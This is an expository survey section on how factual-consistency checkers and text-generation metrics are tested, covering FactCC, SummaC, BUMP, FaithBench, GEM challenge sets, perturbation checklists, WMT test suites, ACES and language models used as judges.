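The measured effect of machine transcription on summaries depends on the metric. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared summaries of human transcripts with summaries of machine transcripts, including transcripts of medical conversations. BERTScore, a metric that compares the meanings of words in two texts, showed no significant difference. A language model acting as judge scored the summaries of machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average. The judge is the better measure, since its ratings of the summaries of human transcripts had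 a correlation of 0.82 with human experts' ratings. A wrong drug name could harm a patient while hardly changing the overall similarity of two texts.

*SAUCE* (2026) follows a Spanish telephone conversation through machine translation, and then through speech recognition and translation together, with one fact changing at each step. In the original summary, a man called Carlos did not receive assistance. After translation he did not receive attention, and after speech recognition and translation he showed a lack of interest. Other parts of the summary became vaguer but stayed true. A faithfulness score alone would miss this loss of detail, so *SAUCE* also measures coverage, which is how much of the important content the summary keeps. Scores from SummaC, an established checker, did not consistently reflect the decline. A single conversation cannot show how common such changes are.

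Language models can also write a different summary each time they are given the same document. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) argues that one summary per document is therefore an unreliable basis for judging a model. As with edited questions, a tester needs to run the model repeatedly on the clean transcripts for comparison.

### Training a checker on planted errors

Kryściński and colleagues built one of the best-known checkers, FactCC (2020), without human-labelled training data. They took sentences from news articles, which count as true because they come from the article itself, and used rules to make some of them false. The rules swap a name or number, change a pronoun, or add or remove a negation. "The council closed the library" might become "The mayor closed the library" or "The council did not close the library". They then trained a BERT model to tell the false sentences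 from the true ones. Robustness tests can also use edits that should change the right answer, but FactCC uses the edited examples for training.

Errors inserted by rule may be easier to detect than real ones, because the rest of the sentence is a near copy of the article. A summariser can also make errors that no simple rule reproduces, such as wrongly stating that one true fact caused another. Rules can leave traces, such as a name that does not fit the sentence, which a checker can learn to detect without comparing the sentence with the article.

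FactCC's results are what one would expect if it had learned its own rules too well. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, report its scores on SummaC, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in 2022. SummaC combines six existing datasets, converts their various rating scales into "faithful" or "unfaithful", and gives each dataset a validation set and a test set. Some of the balanced accuracies were:

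| | CoGenSumm | SummEval | FRANK | Polytope | FactCC | XSumFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test summaries | 400 | 850 | 1,575 | 634 | 503 | 1,250 |
| FactCC | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 75.9 | 57.6 |
| NLI model on whole articles | 57.6 | 66.6 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 57.5 |
| SummaC, averaging version | 70.4 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 62.0 | 83.8 | 58.4 |
| SummaC, trained version | 64.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 62.7 | 89.5 | 66.4 |
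| ChatGPT | 63.3 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 56.9 | 74.7 | 64.7 |

FactCC scored 75.9% on the test set from its own project and no more than 63.1% on the others.

Laban and colleagues introduced a checker, also called SummaC, with the benchmark. NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences, so they do badly when the premise is a whole article. The checker instead compares each summary sentence with each article sentence and uses the strongest support it finds. On SummEval, this raised balanced accuracy from 66.6% to 78.7% with no training on summaries. It hardly helped on XSumFaith, perhaps because an XSum summary can condense several parts of the article, so that no single article sentence supports all of it. The trained version scored 89.5% on the FactCC set, but this probably overstates its accuracy because, as Jia and colleagues point out, its artificial training data may resemble that set.

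### Sorting errors by type

FRANK (2021), one of the six datasets, added a classification of errors. Its annotators marked the types of error in each summary, such as the wrong person, the wrong action or a pronoun that refers to nobody. Its 2,246 summaries come partly from CNN/DailyMail and partly from XSum, and checkers perform differently on the two. According to Jia and colleagues, FactCC's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.49 on the CNN/DailyMail part and 0.07 on the XSum part. For ChatGPT, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.34.

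A combined score over both parts of FRANK can therefore be misleading. BARTScore, which measures the probability that the summariser BART assigns to a summary, had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on the whole dataset, but correlations of only 0.56 and 0.17 within the two parts. If XSum summaries are more often unfaithful, a checker can do well on the mixture just by recognising which source a summary comes from, but this doesn't help when the two parts are scored separately.

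Even within one source, unfaithful summaries may differ from faithful ones in length or style, and one summary may contain several errors. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by having crowd workers introduce one error at a time into reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail, changing as little as possible. The result is 889 pairs, each with an original and an edited summary of the same article.

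For 693 of the pairs, the instructions specified one of seven types of error. Six types covered errors in the action, the people or things involved, or the circumstances, such as time and place, each of which could be intrinsic (using information from elsewhere in the article) or extrinsic (using information not in the article). The seventh type was a pronoun or other reference with the wrong antecedent. In one pair, the value of a shipment of drugs changed from $105 million to $250 million. This error is intrinsic because the article gives 250 as the shipment's weight in kilograms. The researchers checked every edit and reclassified the 16% that did not fit the requested type. For the remaining 196 pairs, different workers could introduce any error they liked.

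### Consistent but unable to classify

Ma and colleagues scored twelve metrics in two ways. Let m(A, S) be a metric's score for an original summary and m(A, S′) its score for the edited one. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the edited summary scores lower:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[m(A_i, S'_i) < m(A_i, S_i)]$$

The second measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen original summary scores higher than a randomly chosen edited one, which may summarise a different article. Ties count as half, and random guessing gives 50%.

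A metric can do well on consistency and badly on ROC AUC. Suppose it gives the faithful and unfaithful versions of one summary 0.9 and 0.8, and those of another 0.5 and 0.4. Its consistency is 100%, because it scores the faithful version higher in both pairs. But the faithful summary with 0.5 scores below the unfaithful one with 0.8, so the ROC AUC is only 75%, and no single threshold separates the faithful summaries from the unfaithful ones.

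These are some of the results, in per cent, for the pairs with specified errors:

| Metric | Consistency, all errors | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 60.1 |
| CoCo | 90.8 | 88.7 | 92.6 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 71.5 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 70.3 | 74.0 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2 | 57.1 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.1 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
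| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.7 | 59.5 | 57.2 |

The first column also includes errors of reference, which the next two columns exclude. CoCo measures how much less probable a summary becomes when the relevant parts of the article are missing. QAFactEval and Q² generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, here between the summary and the article instead of a reference summary.

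Ma and colleagues conclude that the metrics best at distinguishing faithful from unfaithful summaries tend not to be the most consistent. BARTScore ranks first for consistency but fifth for ROC AUC, and Q² ranks second to last for consistency but second for ROC AUC. Across all twelve metrics, however, the two rankings have a positive correlation of about 0.27. Ties may explain some of Q²'s low consistency. If none of its questions concerns the edited word, both versions can get the same score. A tie counts as a failure for consistency but as half a success for ROC AUC.

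Which measure matters more depends on what the checker is for. A checker used to pick the more faithful of two summaries of the same article needs high consistency. A checker that a newspaper uses to block unfaithful summaries automatically needs a high ROC AUC, so BARTScore, at 60.1%, would be of little use for that.

Intrinsic errors were harder than extrinsic ones for all twelve metrics. ROUGE-2 scored only 57.1% on intrinsic errors because, as in HANS, a false statement can share many words with its source. FactCC did little better than chance even on the kinds of error its rules produce. It detected 61.7% of the errors in which a person had inserted a wrong name or thing drawn from the article. On the pairs where workers could introduce any error, its consistency was 48.0%.

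### Are errors written by people easier or harder to detect?

Ma and colleagues found that their human-written errors were harder for checkers to detect than errors made by summarisers. Most metrics had a ROC AUC between 50% and 70% on BUMP, compared with 70% to 84% on QAGS-C, a set of machine-written summaries from the same news source. Planted errors can therefore be harder to detect than real ones, depending on whether a rule or a person plants them.

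But the two tests differ in more than who made the errors. BUMP pairs each unfaithful summary with a nearly identical faithful one, so a checker can't use length or style to tell them apart. In QAGS-C, unfaithful summaries may copy less from their articles than faithful ones do, in which case a checker that only measures copying would score well. Such differences could explain the higher scores on QAGS-C. Researchers could isolate the effect of who made the error by correcting machine-written unfaithful summaries with as few changes as possible, then comparing checkers' scores on these new pairs with their scores on BUMP's.

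Some of the original summaries in BUMP may contain mistakes. This has little effect on consistency, because the edited version is still worse than the original. It does affect ROC AUC, which counts every original as faithful and so penalises a checker for correctly giving a flawed one a low score. Ma and colleagues therefore avoided XSum, whose reference summaries are often unfaithful.

BUMP also has no harmless edits, so a metric that gave a lower score to any edited summary would achieve perfect consistency without detecting any errors. BARTScore may be especially prone to this, because it measures how probable the text is, and the version in the study had been trained on CNN/DailyMail. A crowd worker's awkward but accurate rewording might also have lowered its score.

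### Edits that a checker should ignore

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six checkers by having GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should leave their faithfulness unchanged. The model paraphrased them, simplified them, swapped in synonyms, used a less varied vocabulary, shortened them, rephrased statements as equivalent negations, and added a true sentence from the source. The sources were science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers.

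Most checkers cannot read such long texts at once. Mujahid and colleagues therefore retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, added the sentences around them, and had the checker score the summary sentence against each of these snippets. They kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged these scores over the summary. A sentence, true or false, can pass this test only if a single snippet appears to support it, so a true sentence can fail if its evidence lies in two distant places.

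The edits changed all six checkers' scores to some extent. Most of the checkers handled equivalent negations poorly, including UniEval on all three datasets and MiniCheck on the court judgments. In one place the paper describes UniEval as sensitive to most of the edits, and in another as relatively robust, so its other results are hard to summarise.

BARTScore fell after nearly every edit on the court judgments but was fairly stable on the other two datasets. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that long sentences and legal jargon are responsible, but different starting scores may be a simpler explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, BARTScore gave the unedited summaries about 0.15 for the judgments and only 0.03 for the other datasets, where it could therefore fall by no more than about 0.03. MiniCheck, one of the most stable checkers, also gave low scores to the unedited stories and papers (0.11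 to 0.19), and had the most trouble on the judgments, where its scores began at 0.47 to 0.60. A checker that rates almost everything as unsupported will look stable, so researchers should compare relative changes or count how often an edit changes the verdict.

Some of the edits may also change the meaning. An NLI model checked them, but no person did, and NLI models have trouble with negation themselves. If GPT-4o sometimes got an "equivalent" negation wrong, a checker was right to lower its score. The study has no human ratings of faithfulness, so it measures whether checkers are stable, not whether they are accurate. BUMP and this test are most useful together, because a good checker should lower its score for BUMP's edits and keep it the same for this test's edits.

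### Testing checkers on modern summaries

SummEdits (2023), by Laban and colleagues, combines both kinds of edit in one benchmark. People first confirm that a summary is faithful. A language model then makes many small changes to it, and annotators mark which versions are still faithful. Because an annotator can judge many versions after reading the source once, labels are much cheaper and more reliable, with agreement between annotators of about 0.9. The benchmark covers ten domains, including news. Most language models of the time scored close to chance, and the best, GPT-4, was about 8 points below estimated human performance.

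Those errors are still made by editing, whereas FaithBench (2024) uses mistakes that ten language models from eight families made in their own summaries. It keeps the summaries on which popular checkers disagreed, with labels from experts. The experts could go beyond yes or no and mark a passage as questionable, or as unsupported but benign. Even the best checkers were right only about half the time.

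That figure partly follows from how the summaries were chosen. If two checkers disagree about whether a summary is faithful, exactly one of them is right, so on a set of only such cases their average accuracy is 50% whatever their skill. Choosing summaries on which several checkers disagree similarly pulls their scores towards 50%. As with ANLI, the scores do not estimate how often a checker fails on ordinary examples.

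### When people change their minds about a label

As checkers improve, more of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 235 summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. Each model had to give a reason for its verdict and quote the first unsupported words it found. A summary counted as disputed unless both models agreed with the official label. Two of the researchers judged 41 disputed summaries from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. They worked separately at first, but both could see the official label and the models' reasons.

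They often sided with the models. When both models disagreed with the official label, the final decision went to the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. With the new labels, the models' accuracy on QAGS-C rose:

| Model | Accuracy with the original labels | Accuracy with the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |

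Relabelling at most 41 summaries therefore widened the gap between the models from 1.7 points to 6.0. On SummEval, the estimated gains were 2.3 points for GPT and 3.8 for Gemini, assuming that the 142 unexamined disputes would have been resolved the same way as the other 100.

Atasoy and colleagues conclude that the models had detected subtle errors that human annotators missed. This is plausible, because a reader can easily overlook one wrong word in a summary, and checking that word against the article is simple once someone points it out. The researchers also did not accept any model's judgement automatically: when GPT alone disagreed with the others on QAGS-C, they accepted its label in only 1 of 12 cases. Some of SummEval's labels were already doubtful, because a summary is labelled "unfaithful" if even one of the three experts scored it below 5 out of 5. The models agreed that 29 such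 summaries were faithful, and the final decision upheld this in 21 cases.

The reasons may also have persuaded the judges, and Atasoy and colleagues say that seeing the reasons and quoted words can have this effect. A claim that a summary was unfaithful came with a quotation and an argument, but there was no specific evidence to quote for a claim that it was faithful. On QAGS-C, 34 of the 41 final labels were "unfaithful". When both models called a SummEval summary unfaithful against the official label, the judges sided with the models all 34 times. The two judges also used their own definitions of hallucination, so some changed labels may reflect a stricter standard rather than a corrected mistake.

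The procedure favours the models in two further ways. If the judges still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a vote among the official label, both models and both judges. When both models disagreed with the label, one judge's support gave them a three-to-two majority. This can have decided only a few cases, since the judges initially disagreed on 5 summaries from QAGS-C and 17 from SummEval. The models probably benefited more because nobody re-examined the 194 QAGS-C summaries on which both had agreed with the official label. Correcting any wrong labels there would have lowered both models' accuracy.

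Both explanations are probably true of some labels, and the published figures cannot distinguish between them. A fairer study would mix disputed summaries with undisputed ones and hide the official labels. Some judges would see no reasons, some the model's real reasons, and some equally confident arguments for the opposite verdict. If the judges who saw no reasons also disagreed with the official labels, the benchmark was wrong. If the verdicts followed whichever argument the judges read, the models had mainly been persuasive.

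## How does a challenge set work when many different outputs are correct?

When an edit changes an NLI model's answer from "entailment" to "neutral", a tester who knows the right label can tell whether the change was an error. Generated text is harder to mark because its wording can change without becoming wrong. Suppose a system is given two facts, that a restaurant is cheap and that it serves Italian food, and writes "This is a cheap Italian restaurant." If the tester swaps the order of the facts and the system writes "The restaurant serves Italian food at low prices", most of the wording has changed but the output is still correct. "This is an Italian restaurant" would keep most of the original words but omit the fact that the restaurant is cheap.

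A tester therefore can't require the output to stay the same, and can't count changed words as errors. Mille and colleagues had to deal with this when they built challenge sets for the GEM benchmark. They compared scores on edited inputs with scores on the originals, and described the outputs with three kinds of measure:

| Kind | Measures | What they register |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | BLEU, ROUGE | words shared with the reference |
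| Meaning | BLEURT for English, BERTScore for other languages | similarity of meaning to the reference |
| Diversity | vocabulary size, output length, variety of words, local recall | how varied the outputs are, and how many of the less predictable reference words they contain |

A harmless rewording should lower overlap scores but barely change meaning scores. If both fall, the output has probably got worse. If the vocabulary also grows, the model may be adding words that the input doesn't support. These patterns are only clues, and Mille and colleagues say their suites don't replace quality control or studies with human judges.

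### What the parent set makes possible

Let g be the model, T the edit, and m a metric that compares an output with the reference r. For a parent set of n inputs, the effect of the edit on the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m\big(g(T(x_i)), r_i\big) - m\big(g(x_i), r_i\big)\Big]$$

BLEU is normally calculated over a whole set of outputs, so the tester subtracts one set's score from the other's. Suppose a summariser has a ROUGE score of 40 on the full test set, 37 on the 500 parents and 36 on their edited versions. The edit lowered the score by one point. Comparing the edited versions with the full test set would give a drop of four points, but three of those points are the difference between the full set and the unedited parents.

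Mille and colleagues describe the edit as an intervention and the change in score as its causal effect. The edited inputs have the same topics, difficulty and references as the originals, so only the edit (and any randomness in the model) can explain a difference between the scores. A difference in score between subpopulations can't be attributed to a single feature in this way, because inputs with seven facts differ from inputs with one in length, but perhaps also in subject and in how well the model's training data covers that subject.

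The causal reading applies to the score. It extends to the quality of the text only under two conditions, either of which can fail. The references must suit the edited inputs as well as they suited the originals, and the metric must respond to errors.

### Eighty sets in twelve suites

In some of the twelve suites, the model turns structured data into text, for example by describing restaurants in English or Czech. In others, it simplifies sentences, summarises news in English, German or Spanish, or replies in a dialogue.

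| Category | Sets | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations | 31 | slices by type of dialogue act, familiarity of the content, people described, structure and size of the input |
| Transformations | 24 | typing errors (8), scrambled input order (7), translation into German and back (4), final punctuation removed (4), numbers replaced (1) |
| Data shift | 25 | samples of the training data (11), samples of the validation data (11), news about Covid-19 (3) |

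Most of the transformed and shifted sets have about 500 items, to save computing. The training samples are there to detect overfitting.

The figure of 80 understates how many scores there are to read, because one subpopulation set can contain hundreds of slices. ToTTo, a dataset in which a model describes highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table, has 693 slices for table size alone. With 56 measures and 940 slices and sets, each model gets 52,640 scores. Many are bound to look odd by chance, and Mille and colleagues could discuss only a few.

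### What the suites revealed about mT5

They fine-tuned four versions of mT5, a multilingual text generator, with between 300 million and 3.7 billion parameters. The most detailed results are for the English part of WebNLG. Each input is a set of one to seven facts, each with a subject, a property and an object, such as a building, the property "architect" and the architect's name.

| mT5 version | BLEU, validation | BLEU, test | BLEU, 1 fact | BLEU, 3 facts | BLEU, 7 facts | BLEURT, 1 fact | BLEURT, 7 facts |
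|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 30.7 | 42.9 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Base | 66.2 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Large | 65.9 | 46.5 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 49.0 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| XL | 65.2 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

On the validation set, the four models score within about a point of each other, and the largest scores lowest. On the test set, scores rise with model size and span 14 points. A developer who looked only at validation scores would see no reason to choose the largest model. Scores fell when parts of an input had not occurred in the training data, so the models probably differ more on the test set because it contains unfamiliar material.

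BLEURT falls as the number of facts grows, but BLEU does not, although Mille and colleagues report that both do. The base model's BLEU falls from 47.3 to 40.1 at three facts and then rises to 43.2 at seven, and the small model scores higher on seven facts than on one. Inputs with many facts may tend to concern more familiar subjects, or BLEU may miss the kind of mistake that models make in longer texts. Deleting facts one at a time from the seven-fact inputs would hold the subject constant, but someone would have to shorten the references to match.

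The Czech restaurant data showed no such pattern. The base model scored lowest on inputs with a single item (5.3 BLEU) and between 18.5 and 23.7 on longer ones. Its test score (19.3) was slightly higher than its validation score (17.1). But while building the slices, Mille and colleagues noticed that every restaurant name and address in the test set also appears in the training data, so the small gap between the two scores may only reflect the lack of new names and addresses. Input size had no consistent effect on ToTTo or the dialogue data either, so testers can't assume that longer inputs are harder.

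Scores on the three sets of Covid-19 news were almost 40% lower than on the ordinary test sets. The size of this drop is hard to believe because the published figures are in BERTScore, which Mille and colleagues say tends to lie between 0.9 and 1.0. A 40% drop from 0.9 would leave 0.54, yet Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, mention a nonsensical output that still scored 0.74. The drop itself is more credible than its size, because other metrics also fell. To separate the effect of the new topic from other changes in the news, a tester would also need articles from the same months that don't mention the pandemic.

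Slicing ToTTo by characteristics of the person described raises a question of fairness. The models did better on tables about men than on tables about women, and worse on African Americans than on US citizens as a whole. Scores also varied between people from different continents. The African American slice has only 128 examples, 21 of them about women. Its large share of men can't explain its low score, since the models did better on men, but other things might, such as the sports or professions in the tables. Wikidata, the source of these labels, also records ethnicity for very few people, and those few may not be typical.

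A slice can be too small to be informative. English WebNLG scores depended strongly on whether the facts in an input shared subjects or objects, while Russian scores seemed unaffected. But the Russian test set has only three inputs in which something is the subject of one fact and the object of another, so there was little data on that kind of sharing. The Russian slice for unseen properties contains only one such property.

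### When the input is scrambled

Most performance scores fell after every type of edit, with BLEURT as the main exception. When the input was scrambled, the models' outputs used a larger vocabulary and had lower local recall. Mille and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were relying more on their general knowledge of language and less on the input.

The evidence for this is mixed. The main text says that local recall fell, but the appendix says that it rose in many cases and attributes the rise to more copying from the input. As the paper defines it, local recall takes the words found in exactly one reference and measures what share of them the model also produces, so it doesn't measure copying from the input. A direct test would count how many of the input facts appear in the output, and how many statements in the output have no basis in the input.

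Part of the drop in score may also come from differences that don't make the text worse. A model that describes facts in the order it receives them will produce a differently ordered text when the input is scrambled, with different pronouns and linking words. A reader might find both texts equally good, while BLEU would give a higher score to whichever was closer to the reference.

### An edit that does change the right output

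Mille and colleagues state that none of their transformations changes the expected output, so a good model should score the same before and after. This is reasonable for a missing full stop, but it can't be right for the set in which they replaced numbers in the English WebNLG inputs with random ones.

In an invented example, the input gives a bridge's length as 54 metres, and the reference is "The bridge is 54 metres long". The edit changes 54 to 83 in the input, and the model correctly writes "The bridge is 83 metres long". If the reference still has the old number, the output matches five of its six words but none of its three four-word sequences. A model that ignored its input and wrote 54 would get a perfect score. Comparing scores with the parent set doesn't reveal this problem, because the comparison correctly shows that the edit lowered the score, but not that the model was penalised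 for a correct answer.

The framework allows an edit to change the reference as well as the input, which would solve the problem, but Mille and colleagues don't say whether they did this for the numbers. Only one of the 24 transformed sets is affected, but it is the one that most directly tests whether a model uses its input. An easier check would be to look for the new number in the output, without using the reference.

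Translation into German and back is less clear-cut. The only safeguard was a filter that rejected versions whose length differed from the original's by more than 35%. It removed 22% of the dialogue inputs and almost none of the news articles. A translation that dropped a "not" would still pass. In the simplification task, translating a sentence twice might even simplify it, leaving the model less to do.

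### Putting the metric to the test

Even with suitable references, a drop in a metric means little if the metric responds to the wrong things. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, turned CheckList's approach on the metrics themselves. Instead of editing a model's input, they edited good outputs and checked whether the scores changed as much as a person's would. They wrote 34 templates for six tasks, each aimed at one quality of the text:

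| Task | Quality | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | adequacy | It will rain on Monday. | It will not rain on Monday. |
| Data to text | correctness | The cricketer was born in 1990. | The cricketer was born in 1950. |
| Writing questions | answerability | When was he born? | Was he born? |
| All tasks | fluency | He doesn't know how to bake. | He don't know how to bake. |
| All tasks | none | The mangoes are delicious. | The mangoes are tasty. |

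Separating the qualities made sense because scores for different qualities in existing human ratings were often only weakly correlated. For example, a text generated from data can be fluent but leave out half of the data. Sai and colleagues compared 25 metrics with such ratings and calculated 271 correlations. They describe 228 as poor (below 0.3) and only two as high (above 0.5).

For the templates, 15 computer science graduates gave each type of edit a penalty from 0 to 10. Let p be the original text and p̂ the edited one, h the human score and f the metric's score, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The deviation of the metric is

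$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

Suppose the average penalty for adding "not" to the weather forecast is 8 out of 10, so the human score falls from 1 to 0.2. If the metric's score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, the deviation is −0.80 − (−0.05) = −0.75. A negative deviation means that the metric is too lenient. For "tasty" in place of "delicious", the penalty might be 0.5 out of 10. If the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the deviation is −0.05 − (−0.25) = 0.20, and the metric is too harsh. A deviation of zero means that the metric and the people agree. These invented scores show why a tester needs harmless edits, which BUMP lacks, as well as harmful ones.

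The formula can underrate metrics that use only a small part of their scale, as BERTScore usually does. Suppose a metric takes off 0.05 for a negation and 0.005 for a synonym. It sensibly penalizes the synonym a tenth as much as the negation, but its deviation for the negation is still −0.75. Stretching its scale would improve the result without making the metric any better at detecting errors. Counting how often the wrong text scores lower than the right one, as BUMP does for summaries, avoids this problem. The formula also uses one penalty per template rather than per sentence, so it treats every changed name or number as equally serious.

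The main findings don't depend on small differences. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, which compare meanings and were among the best metrics in the correlation study, all scored translations much too highly when they contained negations, antonyms, or changed names or numbers. In the bridge example, BLEU would penalise a model for writing the new number correctly, and a metric based on meaning might barely lower the score if the model got the number wrong.

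The metrics also had different strengths. BLEURT and MoverScore matched human judgments of jumbled words more closely than BERTScore did, while BERTScore was better than BLEURT at treating "two" as equivalent to "2". In summaries, most metrics failed to detect reordered sentences, repeated sentences and nouns replaced by unclear pronouns.

One of the dialogue templates is an unfair test of the metrics. It replaces a reply with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", and no metric lowered its score as much as the human annotators did. Sai and colleagues explain that the annotators penalised this edit heavily because a system that often gives such replies is annoying. But a metric that scores one reply at a time can't account for how often the system gives them, and a single request to repeat may be reasonable.

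Leiter and colleagues tried using automatic attacks to find a metric's faults and concluded that the available methods were unsuitable, because their edits don't preserve meaning. If an attack changes what a translation says, a lower score is correct. They give a better kind of test, in which the reference is "Jane loves Joe" and the candidates are "It is Joe that Jane adores" and "Joe loves Jane". A metric that counts matching words will prefer the second candidate, which reverses who loves whom.

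### GEM grows

The second version of the benchmark dealt mainly with practical obstacles. Adding a dataset to the first version was complicated because its organisers managed the data centrally, and different metrics could require conflicting software. In *GEMv2*, Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) gave each dataset its own repository and loading code, and let metrics run in separate software environments. The benchmark grew from 13 datasets to 40 and from 18 languages to 51. Seventeen of the datasets have challenge sets, one of which contains weather reports selected for the complex links between their statements.

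The 40 datasets cover 51 languages, but unevenly. English appears in 28 datasets, while 33 of the languages appear in only one each. Most of the variety comes from three multilingual collections. A model's score for Welsh or Yoruba is therefore based on a single dataset, so readers can't tell from it whether a weakness is specific to the language or to the task.

GEMv2 also keeps the outputs that developers submit for scoring, which may prove more useful than the extra datasets. Researchers often compare a new system with old ones by copying published scores, which other teams may have calculated with different settings. With the saved outputs, anyone can score old systems with a new metric or look for a fault that nobody had thought of when the systems were new.

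### Questions that any good translation must answer

Translation has the longest history of this kind of testing. To allow for many correct outputs, the English–French challenge set that Isabelle and colleagues published in 2017 pairs each sentence with a yes-or-no question about the one difficulty it contains. A person reads the system's translation and answers the question.

For example, "The calls from his mother have stopped" needs a plural verb in French, because the subject is "calls", not "mother". "Les appels de sa mère ont cessé" and "Les appels de sa mère se sont arrêtés" both pass, although they use different verbs. "Les appels de sa mère a cessé" fails, even though it differs from the first translation by only one short word. The tester doesn't need to list every correct translation, only to know one property they share. However, a pass covers only that property, so a translation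 with a plural verb could still mistranslate "mother" as "aunt".

Researchers can apply such sets to many systems at once through the yearly evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. According to WMT's *Subtask* page on test suites, a team contributes source texts, which developers translate along with the ordinary test. The organisers then return these translations to the team, which analyses them and writes a paper. The team thus gets translations from all the participating systems without having to run any of them. The 2025 round was titled "Help us break LLMs, Vol. 2" (WMT, 2025). This year's round is the eighth in a row, and WMT now explicitly allows teams to use language models both to write a suite and to score the results (WMT, 2026).

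Using a model to write the suite or judge the outputs saves a lot of work. But as with edited inputs, the judge may share the weaknesses of the systems it scores, and a model that doesn't recognise an idiom may also leave it out of a suite it writes. It is safer for a person to write the narrow question and check a sample of the model's answers.

The ordinary WMT test has become harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems, with human evaluation for half of the pairs. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on its own translation model, the company Cohere described WMT24++, a well-known older test set, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 WMT test. Cohere also says its model came first on the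 2026 test across all the languages combined. It had finished building the model before WMT released that test, which rules out direct training on it.

### ACES and the metrics for translation

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou built ACES in 2022 to do for translation metrics what BUMP does for summary checkers, on a much larger scale. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error, from missing words to mistakes that only general knowledge can reveal. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The metric should score the good translation higher. With C correct choices and D wrong ones, the result is

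$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A metric that is right 80% of the time gets 0.6, and guessing gets 0.

No metric was best on every kind of error, and many seemed to make too little use of the source sentence. The source matters, for example, if a French text mentions "sa cousine", a female cousin, and the English reference is "Her cousin arrived." If one system writes "Her female cousin arrived" and another writes "Her male cousin arrived", the reference fits both equally well, so a metric can identify the correct translation only by using the French.

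The source will probably matter more in future because the references are changing. WMT (2026) says that any references in the 2026 evaluation of metrics will be machine translations, either corrected by people or selected and reviewed automatically, and that some language pairs will probably have none. A reference that began as one system's output may favour systems with a similar style. Metric developers are expected to run their metrics on collected challenge sets as well as on the translations from the main test.

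### Language models as judges

Many of the newest metrics are prompts. The user shows a language model the source and the translation and asks for a score, or shows it two translations and asks which is better. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in the WMT25 evaluation that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older metrics that use reference translations were better at scoring single segments, typically a sentence or a paragraph.

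These results are compatible because averaging reduces random error. If a judge's random error on one segment is typically 20 points out of 100, the error of its average over 500 segments is about 0.9 points. A judge can therefore rank systems well and still be unreliable on any one translation. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward long or formal translations. Random error affects challenge sets more than ordinary tests, because a challenge set may have only a few sentences for each difficulty.

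Cohere cites the same WMT25 results to claim more broadly that traditional metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and that strong language models excel at evaluation. This claim leaves out the finding about single segments. The advantage of the largest models as judges may also be shrinking already, since *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the 2026 findings paper on metrics, which has the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

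Judges also become less trustworthy once developers use them to build the systems under test. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes several translations of each segment, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one with the most votes. This may well produce better translations, but it also selects whatever the judges happen to like, so a similar judge would probably overrate the system. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) gave the same warning about automatic rankings of systems that choose among their own candidates, and left the official ranking to people.

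Some tests now measure how well models judge outputs. In one part of the WMT25 competition on multilingual instructions, models rated replies from 1 to 7 in languages including Lithuanian, and their ratings were compared with human ratings. Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) list evaluation among the "persistent hurdles" in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*.

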